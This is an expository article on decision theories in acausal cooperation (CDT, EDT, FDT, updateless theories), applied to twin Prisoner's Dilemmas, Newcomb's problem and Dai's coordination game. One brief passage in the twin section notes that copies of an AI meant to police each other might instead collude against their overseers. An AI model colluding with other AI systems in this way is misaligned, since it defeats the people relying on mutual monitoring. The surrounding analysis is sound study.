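# Decision procedures and the joint policies they recommend in acausal cooperation

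## Acts, policies and the procedures that produce them

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate with or affect one another. Their choices are linked because the agents are copies, predict each other, or reason alike. In the simplest case, two copies of the same computer program run in separate rooms. Each must cooperate or defect, and both cooperate.

Their choice could be an act, cooperating on this one occasion, or a policy, which would also cover the messages that never reached them. It could also be a pair of policies, one for each room, or the algorithm that both rooms contain. Writers on the subject move between these descriptions, usually without harm, because in easy cases they all lead to the same act. In harder cases they don't, so the terms need fixed meanings.

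### The game and the vocabulary

The two copies are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered in 1950. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1983) uses these payoffs, which he took from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

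| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defecting *dominates* cooperating, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. For a game of this kind, Hofstadter also requires that the average of the highest and lowest payoffs, here 2.5, be less than the reward for mutual cooperation. Otherwise two players who met repeatedly could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating.

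Now suppose that a letter tells each player about the game, and that the letter comes on either white or blue paper. The colour has no effect on the payoffs. An *act* is what an agent does on one occasion, such as cooperating after opening a white letter. A *policy* is a map that gives an act for every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two acts there are four policies:

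| Policy | White letter | Blue letter |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Cooperate on white only | cooperate | defect |
| Cooperate on blue only | defect | cooperate |
| Always defect | defect | defect |

A policy specifies an act for the blue letter even if only white ones ever arrive. With *k* acts and *n* possible observations there are *k*ⁿ policies, so the number grows quickly. Two acts and ten colours of paper give 1,024 policies.

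A *joint policy* consists of one policy for each agent, evaluated as a whole. Two players with four policies each have sixteen possible joint policies. The payoff from a policy depends on the other player's policy. For example, a player who always cooperates gets 3 if the other player also always cooperates, and nothing if the other player always defects.

A *decision procedure* is the algorithm or program that an agent runs to reach its act or policy. It differs from a policy because many procedures can produce the same policy. The shortest program for "always cooperate" has one line, which returns "cooperate" without reading the letter. Another program looks up the colour in a stored table whose two entries are both "cooperate". A third scores all four policies, finds that "always cooperate" scores highest, and returns that policy's act for the letter received. A fourth does the same as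 the third, but first multiplies two large numbers and discards the result. Since a programmer can add useless steps without limit, each of the four policies has infinitely many programs. A deterministic program that always finishes has exactly one policy, but knowing how an agent would respond to every possible letter is not enough to identify the program it ran.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the post that introduced updateless decision theory, describes an agent with source code S, an input X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and an output Y. It then considers a different subroutine, S′, that always returns the same output as S given the same input. S and S′ are different procedures with the same policy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes a similar point with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may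 differ in design, but if both work, both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, describes agents that "share similar functional subroutines in their policies". On the definitions above, a policy has no subroutines, just as a multiplication table contains no method of multiplying. Only a procedure that computes the policy can have subroutines.

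### What a shared program rules out

Two players with two acts each can produce four pairs of acts. Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same letter can produce only two of these pairs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The payoffs of 5 and 0 are then impossible, so the players get either 3 each or 1 each. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the two acts as logically connected, though neither causes the other. Policies are restricted in a similar way. Of the sixteen joint policies, identical programs can realise only the four in which both players have the same policy.

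The restriction on acts needs both of its conditions. If one copy opens a white letter and the other a blue one, a program with the policy "cooperate on white only" will produce one cooperator and one defector. If the program consults a random number generator, and each room has its own, the copies may also act differently. The restriction does not require identical code. Dai's S and S′ would match each other just as reliably, because they have the same policy. The restriction does not determine what either copy ought to do, or which of the two remaining pairs of acts will occur.

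An early argument for cooperating on such grounds was about people rather than programs. Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) reprints a 1983 column about a letter he had sent to twenty friends. Each was to choose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice would count in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen, with the payoffs above in dollars. Each would receive $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter reasoned that if logic alone determines an answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. He concluded that rational players would all make the same choice, and that they would cooperate because $57 is better than $19.

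He called such players *superrational*. His definition is recursive: superrational thinkers include in their calculations the fact that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. He also checked whether they would do better to randomise. If both players in a two-person game cooperate independently with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = 1, so certain cooperation is best. Most of his friends disagreed. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, and the six who cooperated received $15 each.

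Hofstadter never published a full theory. Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, reads him as recommending that a player in a symmetric game reason as if they controlled the other player's policy. Hofstadter himself wrote mostly about a shared course of reasoning, so the idea has for some time had two versions, one about policies and one about procedures.

### Newcomb's problem

The other standard problem replaces the copy with a predictor. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as Newcomb's problem, naming it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if he predicted two-boxing. The agent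 knows all this, but not what he predicted.

| | Agent takes only the opaque box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor expected one-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Predictor expected two-boxing** | $0 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually find $1 million in it, while people who take both usually don't. The argument for taking both is that the contents are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they are. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) says that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus.

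The arguments conflict even if the predictor is far from perfect. If he predicts either choice correctly with probability *R*, one-boxers average *R* × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxers average more whenever *R* exceeds 50.05%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, two people who think alike and know it, gives each of them a Newcomb problem. The other twin's act takes the place of the prediction, and one player's cooperation is a sign that the other cooperates but not a cause of it.

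### What the decision theories recommend

A *decision theory* is a standard for what an agent should choose. A decision procedure may follow the standard exactly or only approximate it. Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a criterion for what makes an act right from a method that a person can use while deciding. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody could actually run the idealised process they are looking for. It would be used to define the best decision precisely, so that practical methods have something to approximate.

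The literature also blurs this distinction. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* defines the ideal decision theory as a "formal decision procedure". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the equation for evidential decision theory can be read as a constraint on how an agent evaluates hypothetical acts, as advice about what information to use, or as a step-by-step algorithm for a machine to execute. The equation specifies a procedure only on the last reading.

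Four families of theory matter here:

- *Causal decision theory* (CDT): choose the act with the best causal effects.
- *Evidential decision theory* (EDT): choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome.
- *Functional decision theory* (FDT): choose the output of one's decision procedure that gives the best outcome, wherever that procedure runs.
- *Updateless* theories: evaluate policies from the beliefs one had before an observation, without discarding the possibilities that the observation rules out.

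All four decision procedures require the agent to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They differ in what the agent should vary and what it should hold fixed when it imagines choosing otherwise.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT treats taking one box as evidence that the box is full, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. CDT holds the probability that the box is full fixed at some value *q*, because the act cannot change it. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any *q*, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

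FDT gives the same two figures as EDT, but for a different reason. It holds that the predictor's model of the agent reflects the same decision procedure that produces the agent's choice, so if she supposes a different output, she must also suppose a different prediction. An updateless theory that treats the prediction in this way gives the same figures. The agent sees nothing informative before choosing, so in this problem choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act.

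Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* notes that choosing a policy in advance and choosing an act after updating lead to the same behaviour in normal problems, but can lead to different behaviour when other agents respond to predictions. FDT and the updateless theories overlap. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT chooses among policies, though their paper mostly compares acts. The first version of Dai's theory, UDT1, picks an act for the observation received, and the second, UDT1.1, picks the whole policy.

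McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out an algorithm of the policy-choosing kind. Before it uses any input, it computes for every input-output mapping *f* the expected utility

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*).

The sum runs over the possible histories *E*. U(*E*) is the value of *E*, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* supposing the algorithm implements *f*. The algorithm finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest score and, given an input X, returns *f*\*(X).

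In the letters example, suppose that both copies always receive the same colour, that white and blue are equally likely, and that M assigns both copies the same mapping. "Always cooperate" then scores 3 and "always defect" scores 1. Each of the two mixed policies scores 2, the average of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The algorithm selects "always cooperate" and, on a white letter, returns "cooperate". The act is the word returned, the policy is the mapping *f*\*, and the procedure is the algorithm that did the scoring. A one-line program that returns "cooperate" without reading the letter has the same policy but is a different procedure, because it does no scoring.

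To score "always defect", though, we have to suppose that the algorithm implements a policy it does not implement. This is a *logical counterfactual*, a supposition that a fixed algorithm gives a different output from the one it actually gives. An ordinary counterfactual changes some physical event, such as the movement of a hand, and the changed world is still possible. But a deterministic program that returns "cooperate" on a given input does so by logical necessity, so supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call such suppositions *counterpossibilities*. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, but they concede that they have no satisfactory general account of how to do this, and in 2017 they considered that the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

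## Two exact copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Two copies of a program receive identical inputs, and each must choose whether to cooperate or defect. When one copy considers cooperating, it can suppose either that only its own choice changes or that both copies' choices change together. It does better by defecting under the first supposition and by cooperating under the second. The twin case has no predictor and no informative observation, so little besides this difference in supposition can explain why the decision theories disagree about it.

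### One payoff formula and two ways to maximise it

Let *p* be the probability that one player cooperates and *q* the probability that the other does. With the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the first player expects

3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − *pq* − *p* + 1.

If she holds *q* fixed, moving from certain defection (*p* = 0) to certain cooperation (*p* = 1) lowers her expected payoff by 1 + *q*, which is 1 against a defector and 2 against a cooperator. So *p* = 0 is best whatever *q* is. The other player's formula is the same with *p* and *q* swapped, so both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

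For exact copies, *p* and *q* are the same number. Substituting *p* for *q* gives 1 + 3*p* − *p*², the expression that Hofstadter maximised. Its slope, 3 − 2*p*, is positive all the way to *p* = 1, so the payoff is highest there, at 3 for each player. The slope is the sum of −(1 + *p*), her loss from her own extra cooperation, and 4 − *p*, her gain from her twin's, which the calculation that held *q* fixed left out.

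The expression also assumes that each copy draws its own random numbers. If both used the same random numbers, they would always act alike, and each would have an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. This payoff is also highest when the copies cooperate with certainty (*p* = 1).

In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose one twin thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will cooperate, whatever she does herself. Her expected payoff is then $10,000 if she cooperates and $11,000 if she defects. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses a case with the same payoffs, objects that she should expect $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, because her twin will make the same choice.

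A causal decision theorist can answer that defecting still dominates, since it pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance depends on what one holds fixed. Defecting is better if one holds the twin's act fixed, but cooperating is better if one holds fixed that the two acts match. The two sides disagree about which to hold fixed, so appealing to dominance does not settle the dispute.

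### Source code, policy and act as separate variables

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares the theories using diagrams with separate variables for an agent's source code, policy and act. It starts from a causal Bayesian network, which combines a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes.

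To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. This changes the variable's effects but not its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it as do(*X* = *x*). To *condition* on *X* = *x* is only to learn that *X* has that value, which can change one's beliefs about its causes as well as its effects. Seeing a barometer fall is a reason to expect rain, but pushing its needle down by hand is not.

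A *mechanised* causal graph adds a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, to represent how that variable responds to its direct causes. In a problem with a single decision, the mechanism behind the agent's act is her policy. For Newcomb's problem, MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the agent's policy to the mechanism behind the prediction, but none from her act to the prediction.

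The twin case needs two acts, two policies and the source code the players share. In each room, a machine compiles the code into a policy, which is a form the machine can run, and the policy then produces an act. MacDermott and colleagues stipulate that the agent knows the code will compile into the same policy for both players. But she can learn what that policy does only by deciding.

### Two ways to change a policy

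A diagram of this kind is incomplete until someone specifies what counts as intervening on each variable. This is usually obvious, but in the twin case "changing the agent's policy" can mean two things.

On the *physical* reading, only the compiled program in her own room changes. A technician could make this change by overwriting one file. The source code and the twin's file stay the same. On the *logical* reading, the source code compiles differently everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too.

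| Reading | What leads to her act | What leads to her twin's act |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | source code → her policy → her act | source code → twin's policy → twin's act |
| **Logical** | her policy → her act | her policy → twin's policy → twin's act |

The logical arrow between the policies could also be drawn in both directions. MacDermott and colleagues draw it from the agent to her twin because they model the situation from one player's point of view. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction between types and tokens. The word "noon", for example, contains two tokens of the letter type *o*. CDT intervenes on a token, which is a particular act in a particular place, while FDT intervenes on the type, which is the output of a decision function wherever anything computes it.

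A third possible change is to the source code, which is upstream of both policies in the physical graph. A programmer who substitutes a cooperating program before the copies are made therefore causes both players to cooperate. If the programmer wants the players to earn as much as possible, CDT recommends this substitution. It differs from the logical reading, which keeps the same program and supposes that its output is different.

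A player cannot avoid that strange supposition by imagining that she runs a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a theory in which the agent works out which other function it would do best to have, and then imitates that function. They find that this does not help in Newcomb's problem, and the same reasoning applies to twins. If the player imagines that she alone runs a different function, her twin still runs the original. To keep the two matched, she has to imagine the original function behaving like the different one, which is the supposition she wanted to avoid.

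Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds a variable for the decision theory that an agent follows. Sjölander judges a theory by how well a population would do if someone imposed it on every member, for instance through education. Imposing EDT on both twins would give them 3 each, and imposing CDT would give them 1 each. But a player in one of the rooms cannot impose a theory on anyone. A causal decision theorist could accept these scores as a reason to teach EDT to future twins and still defect.

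### Six theories and their verdicts

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. On the first, a theory is evidential if it conditions, causal if it intervenes in a physical model, and functional if it intervenes in a logical one. The second separates updateless theories from *updateful* ones, which choose an act and condition on what the agent has observed.

This gives six theories. In the formulas, E is the expected value, *U* the agent's utility, *A* her act, Π her policy and *O* her observations. Each theory recommends the act or policy with the highest expected utility.

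| Theory | Expected utility | Model | Verdict in the twin case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | E[*U* ∣ *A*, *O*] | either | cooperate |
| **CDT** | E[*U* ∣ do(*A*), *O*] | physical | defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | E[*U* ∣ do(*A*), *O*] | logical | cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | E[*U* ∣ Π] | either | cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | E[*U* ∣ do(Π)] | physical | defect |
| **FDT** | E[*U* ∣ do(Π)] | logical | cooperate |

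As far as MacDermott and colleagues know, updateful FDT is new. To model it, they suggest reversing the arrow between policy and act, so that choosing an act logically affects the policy. For simplicity, their version of ordinary FDT always chooses a whole policy.

Within each family, the updateful and updateless theories recommend the same choice to twins, because the players choose once and have no earlier observation to update on. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the same is true of a twin version of any game in which each player makes a single unconditional choice.

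The evidential theories recommend cooperation because the agent can reason backwards along the physical arrows, from her action to its causes. If she learns that she cooperates, she can infer that her policy was to cooperate, that the source code compiles into that policy, and that her twin will cooperate too. With the original payoffs, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. The functional theories give the same figures, but use the logical arrow forwards from her policy to her twin's.

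CDT removes the link between her policy and her act, so she learns nothing about her twin by supposing that she cooperates. With *q* again held fixed, defecting is better by 1 + *q*.

Cooperation between copies can be bad for everyone else. MacDermott and colleagues note that several AI safety proposals have agents police one another, in the hope that they will settle into mutual defection. Agents whose decision theory recommends cooperation might instead collude against their overseers.

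### Choosing a policy and still defecting

Like an FDT agent, an updateless CDT agent chooses a policy without updating on her observations, but she defects against an exact copy. To evaluate the policy of cooperating, she cuts the arrow from her source code to her policy in the causal graph. Her twin's policy is not downstream of the cut, so it stays the same.

The coloured-letter example shows this with more than one policy to choose from. Suppose again that both players receive letters of the same colour, and that white and blue are equally likely. The table gives her expected payoff for each of the sixteen joint policies.

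| Her policy | Twin always cooperates | Twin cooperates on white only | Twin cooperates on blue only | Twin always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Cooperate on white only** | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Cooperate on blue only** | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Updateless CDT compares payoffs within a column because it holds the twin's policy fixed. "Always defect" has the highest payoff in every column, so updateless CDT recommends it whatever a player believes about her twin. FDT compares only the payoffs on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where both players have the same policy, so it recommends "always cooperate".

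McAllister's policy-choosing algorithm selected "always cooperate" in this example only because its probability function M assigned both copies the same mapping. If M held the other copy's mapping fixed, the same algorithm would select "always defect". An agent who chooses a whole policy therefore cooperates only if her model also makes the other copy's policy vary with her own.

This can be easy to miss in Newcomb's problem, because updateless CDT takes one box there. The predictor bases his prediction on the agent's policy, so her policy causally affects the prediction even in the physical graph. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one twin's policy has no such physical effect on the other's.

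### A shared algorithm without a shared mind

Carlsmith finds the twin case convincing but very strange. He imagines two copies in rooms light years apart, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one copy writes, the other writes too, although no signal could pass between them in time. He concludes that each copy controls what the other does, in a sense that matters for her own decision.

Nate Soares replied that the strangeness comes from using "you" for a single physical instance. He argued that when an algorithm runs in several identical places, there is no further fact about which of them is you. He also distinguished a whole mind from the decision algorithm within it. Two people would need copies of the same mind to produce the same drawing, because a drawing can depend on any memory or mood. Since a choice between cooperating and defecting can depend on much less, Soares said that running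 the same decision algorithm is enough for two players to cooperate rationally in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Soares's example was a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both pursue the stag, but a hunter who pursues it alone gets nothing and would have done better hunting hare. If he and Carlsmith played it, both would recognise the game, do the same short calculation and make the same choice. They would probably fail to draw identical pictures, even if they were paid to do so. Soares concluded that the shared calculation controls both hunters and that neither hunter controls the other. Carlsmith found this way of speaking coherent, but he could still imagine feeling that he controlled the other player. He suspected that the remaining disagreement was about words.

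The distinction matters in practice because far more pairs of agents could share a short calculation than a whole mind, but they do have to share it. Soares acknowledged that someone wavering between decision theories draws on much more of their personality and on whatever arguments they have recently heard, which makes their procedure closer to unique. Hofstadter's friends did not all make the same choice, so they evidently did not all reason in the same way.

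Two systems can share an algorithm in this sense without sharing code, as the two calculators do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviours of two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both systems compute it. In the logical graph, too, the intervention is on the agent's policy, not her source code. The shared code is one reason to draw the arrow from her policy to her twin's, but the arrow could also be justified if the twin ran a different program that computed the same function.

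Soares also argues against defecting on the grounds that a causal decision theorist compares outcomes that include an impossible one, "I defect while my twin cooperates". That outcome is impossible, but this isn't quite enough to rule out defecting, because mutual cooperation is also impossible if the program in fact defects on this input. The agent can still compare the two matching outcomes because she doesn't yet know which one the program will produce. But her ignorance does not explain why she should assume the copies' choices still match when she supposes a different output. FDT needs its account of logical dependence to explain that.

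### Cooperating on the evidence alone

An evidentialist can reach the same verdict without any such account. Her act is already evidence about her twin's, whatever explains the connection.

Anthony DiGiovanni uses this point against the "algorithmic ontology", the view that an agent is an algorithm that may run in many places rather than one particular physical thing. He shares the intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy, but denies that this intuition supports the algorithmic view, because someone who regards herself as a single physical thing can also cooperate on evidential grounds. She asks what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to cooperate, given everything else she knows, including her reasoning so far. DiGiovanni thinks algorithms are more plausibly abstractions people use to represent physical processes than basic parts of the world.

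The taxonomy of MacDermott and colleagues gives him some support. They adapted it from three distinctions that Scott Garrabrant drew in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy. The third distinction was between physical and algorithmic views of the agent. Together the three would make eight combinations, but MacDermott and colleagues reduced them to six, partly because the third distinction seems to make no difference to an evidentialist. Her decision is evidence about what similar agents decide elsewhere, and their decisions are evidence about hers.

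Wei Dai defended the algorithmic view against DiGiovanni. He argued that an AI that knows its own source code S could define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". He did not see how to define them as exactly for a physical agent, since even a superintelligence could not know every physical detail of itself. But he conceded that people don't know their own source code either, which made him somewhat suspicious of the algorithmic view. DiGiovanni replied that "decision" may be a vague concept that agents must reason about as best they can.

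Evidential reasoning has its own weakness, because it depends on what the agent already believes about her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who is certain she will not perform an act cannot condition on performing it. A little doubt may not solve the problem. In one of their examples, an agent can take either $1 or $100, and she believes that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disrupts her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 hospital check-up. EDT therefore recommends taking the $1.

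A twin could be in a similar position. If she believes that only a fault in her own room would ever make her cooperate, her cooperation is evidence of a fault and not of cooperation by her twin. She expects about 0 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting, so EDT recommends defecting. FDT still recommends cooperating, because it compares what would happen under different outputs of the function itself. An evidentialist can reply that nobody should be so sure of her choice before she finishes deliberating, but the case for cooperation then depends on which starting beliefs are reasonable.

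An agent can apply her decision theory correctly and still lose out because she has a false belief about the other player. Suppose the other room holds a one-line program that always cooperates, but the agent believes it holds her copy. Under both EDT and FDT she cooperates and gets 3, when defecting would have given her 5.

### Finding out what a logical intervention would do

The theories also require different kinds of knowledge. To apply EDT, an agent can observe similar agents in the same situation and record what they chose and what they received. For CDT, MacDermott and colleagues suggest a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts to similar agents in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. Updateless CDT would need a trial that assigns policies instead. For twins, the experimenter could overwrite the compiled program in one room of each pair. The program in the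 other room would run unchanged, as the physical graph implies.

No comparable trial is available for FDT. An experimenter who edits the source code is testing a different program, and one who overwrites the files in both rooms has only made two physical changes. MacDermott and colleagues observe that people can often imagine the result of a logical intervention, but admit that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know. They think this would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. Yudkowsky and Soares say that inferring logical dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it.

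MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute for FDT. It needs only observed correlations, and it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. Their example is the smoking lesion, an imaginary case where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT advises against smoking because it would be evidence of having the lesion, whereas CDT and FDT recommend smoking.

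Neal, who defends CDT, would like the debate to focus on a version in which the lesion affects a person's decision rule. Neal argues that FDT should recommend smoking there too, because what other people with the same rule decide makes no difference to a smoker. A twin's decision does make a difference, because each player's payoff depends on what the other decides.

The lack of a theory of logical causality matters little in practice for exact copies, because everyone agrees that the same deterministic code gives the same output on the same input. For two programs that are merely similar, such a theory would also have to specify how much of a hypothetical change in one carries over to the other.

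## Two copies that are told different things

Copies of a deterministic program are guaranteed to give the same output only if they receive the same input. If their inputs differ, assuming what the program outputs for one doesn't determine what it outputs for the other. Wei Dai found that this was enough to make UDT1, the first version of his updateless decision theory, fail.

In Dai's game, someone copies an agent and shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then says A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The copies want the same outcome, so unlike players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they have no reason to exploit each other and only need to coordinate.

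People find the game easy. One reader thought of pairing 1 with A and 2 with B, guessed that a copy would think of the same pairing, and answered A. Dai replied that he wanted an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other decision problem it might face, not an account of how a person would solve it. In particular, he wanted to know whether an agent could succeed just by considering the logical connections between its own output and its copy's.

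### Scoring one answer at a time

UDT1 never scores a whole policy. In McAllister's formal version, the algorithm takes the input X it has received and computes, for each possible output Y,

EUₓ(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, *E*) U(*E*).

Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition". M(X, Y, *E*) is the probability of the history *E*, supposing that the algorithm returns Y on input X. Dai's game has four possible histories, AA, AB, BA and BB, where the first letter is copy 1's answer and the second is copy 2's. U is 10 for AB and BA, and 0 for AA and BB.

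Copy 1 receives the input 1 and first scores A. It can rule out BA and BB, because copy 1 outputs B in both. If *a* is the probability that copy 2 outputs B, supposing that the program outputs A on input 1, then the score is EU₁(A) = 10*a*. Copy 1 then scores B. If *b* is the probability that copy 2 outputs A, supposing that the program outputs B on input 1, then the score is EU₁(B) = 10*b*.

The rules of the game determine neither *a* nor *b*. The policies "always A" and "A on 1, B on 2" both output A on input 1, but the first pays nothing and the second pays $10. So outputting A on input 1 has no definite payoff until M supplies an answer for input 2.

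Dai considered two ways for M to do this, and a third is to treat the copies' answers as independent:

| Supposition about copy 2 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| **It gives the same answer as copy 1** | 0 | 0 |
| **It gives the opposite answer** | 10 | 10 |
| **It is equally likely to give either answer** | 5 | 5 |

All three suppositions produce a tie. If the algorithm breaks ties by taking the first option, Copy 1 says A. Copy 2 goes through the same reasoning with the numbers swapped, reaches the same tie, and also says A. Both copies get nothing, even under the second supposition, where each expected $10.

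Some readers objected that M need not treat 1 and 2 symmetrically, because they are different inputs. That is true, and a suitable asymmetry would let UDT1 succeed. But the links between the copies' outputs do not provide that asymmetry, so it would have to come from something else.

UDT1 can also fail when only one policy is best. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes an agent who sees a coin flip and then chooses between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose M gives probability *c* to her simulated self choosing $20, whatever she chooses herself. Then $20 scores 20*c* and $10 scores 10(1 − *c*), so UDT1 takes the $10 whenever *c* is below one third. If both runs start with such a low *c*, both take the $10, and she gets $10 when she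 could have had $20.

### Scoring whole policies

Dai fixed this with UDT1.1, which scores each whole policy *f* as EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*) before it looks at its input. Both copies run this algorithm, so if it implements *f*, copy 1 outputs *f*(1) and copy 2 outputs *f*(2). M can therefore assign that history probability 1 and the other three probability 0.

| Policy *f* | History | EU(*f*) |
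|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | AA | $0 |
| **Always B** | BB | $0 |
| **A on 1, B on 2** | AB | $10 |
| **B on 1, A on 2** | BA | $10 |

Two policies tie for first place. If the algorithm breaks the tie by taking the one listed first, both copies select "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy looks at its number only after selecting the policy. Copy 1 then says A, copy 2 says B, and each gets $10. In the coin example, "always $20" scores 20, "always $10" scores 10, and the two mixed policies score 0, so UDT1.1 takes the $20.

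In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, used ordinary game theory to get the same answer to Dai's game. He placed the two copies' choices one after the other in a single game tree and treated them as moves by one player. At each move, the player knows which number she has seen but remembers nothing else. Her best strategy is to give a different answer for each number.

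The copies share a policy but act differently. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) make this point about teams of machines in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, which covers games where all players receive the same payoff. If every player is equally likely to end up in each role, then choosing plans before anyone knows their role is a symmetric game, even when the roles are very different. Emmons and colleagues compare this with the "veil of ignorance", which philosophers use to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

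The copies need the numbers to be sure of giving different answers. Scott Garrabrant asked Slepnev what would happen if two identical copies in identical situations had to choose differently, with no label to tell them apart. Deterministic copies would always fail. If each copy used its own source of randomness to say A with probability *p*, they would differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. With Dai's payoffs, they would average at most $5.

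Emmons and colleagues give a similar example with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. Taxis that share a strategy can do no better than each tossing a coin, which gives 1.5 on average.

With more agents, randomising can become useless. In another of their examples, ten robots get 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Unlabelled robots that try for the higher reward do best to choose *b* with probability one tenth and *c* otherwise, but even then they succeed only about 39% of the time, so they should all choose *a* instead. If the robots were numbered, they could share a policy in which robot 1 chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*.

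### Building the answer into UDT1

McAllister replied to Dai that UDT1 could win the game without any repair, since its definition leaves M open. All it needs is an M that makes these predictions:

| Copy | Answer being scored | Predicted history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A | AB | $10 |
| **1** | B | BB | $0 |
| **2** | A | AA | $0 |
| **2** | B | AB | $10 |

Copy 1 therefore says A and copy 2 says B. McAllister argued that the predictions for the rejected answers are also sensible. If someone tampered with copy 1 to make it say B, copy 2 would still say B, and the history would be BB, as predicted.

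Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these discussions, called this cheating. By adjusting M, a programmer can make a UDT1 agent take any available act in any problem, including the worst act. The table above contains the policy "A on 1, B on 2" because it fixes copy 2's answer at B before copy 1 chooses. McAllister found that policy and wrote it into M, so UDT1 did not work it out itself.

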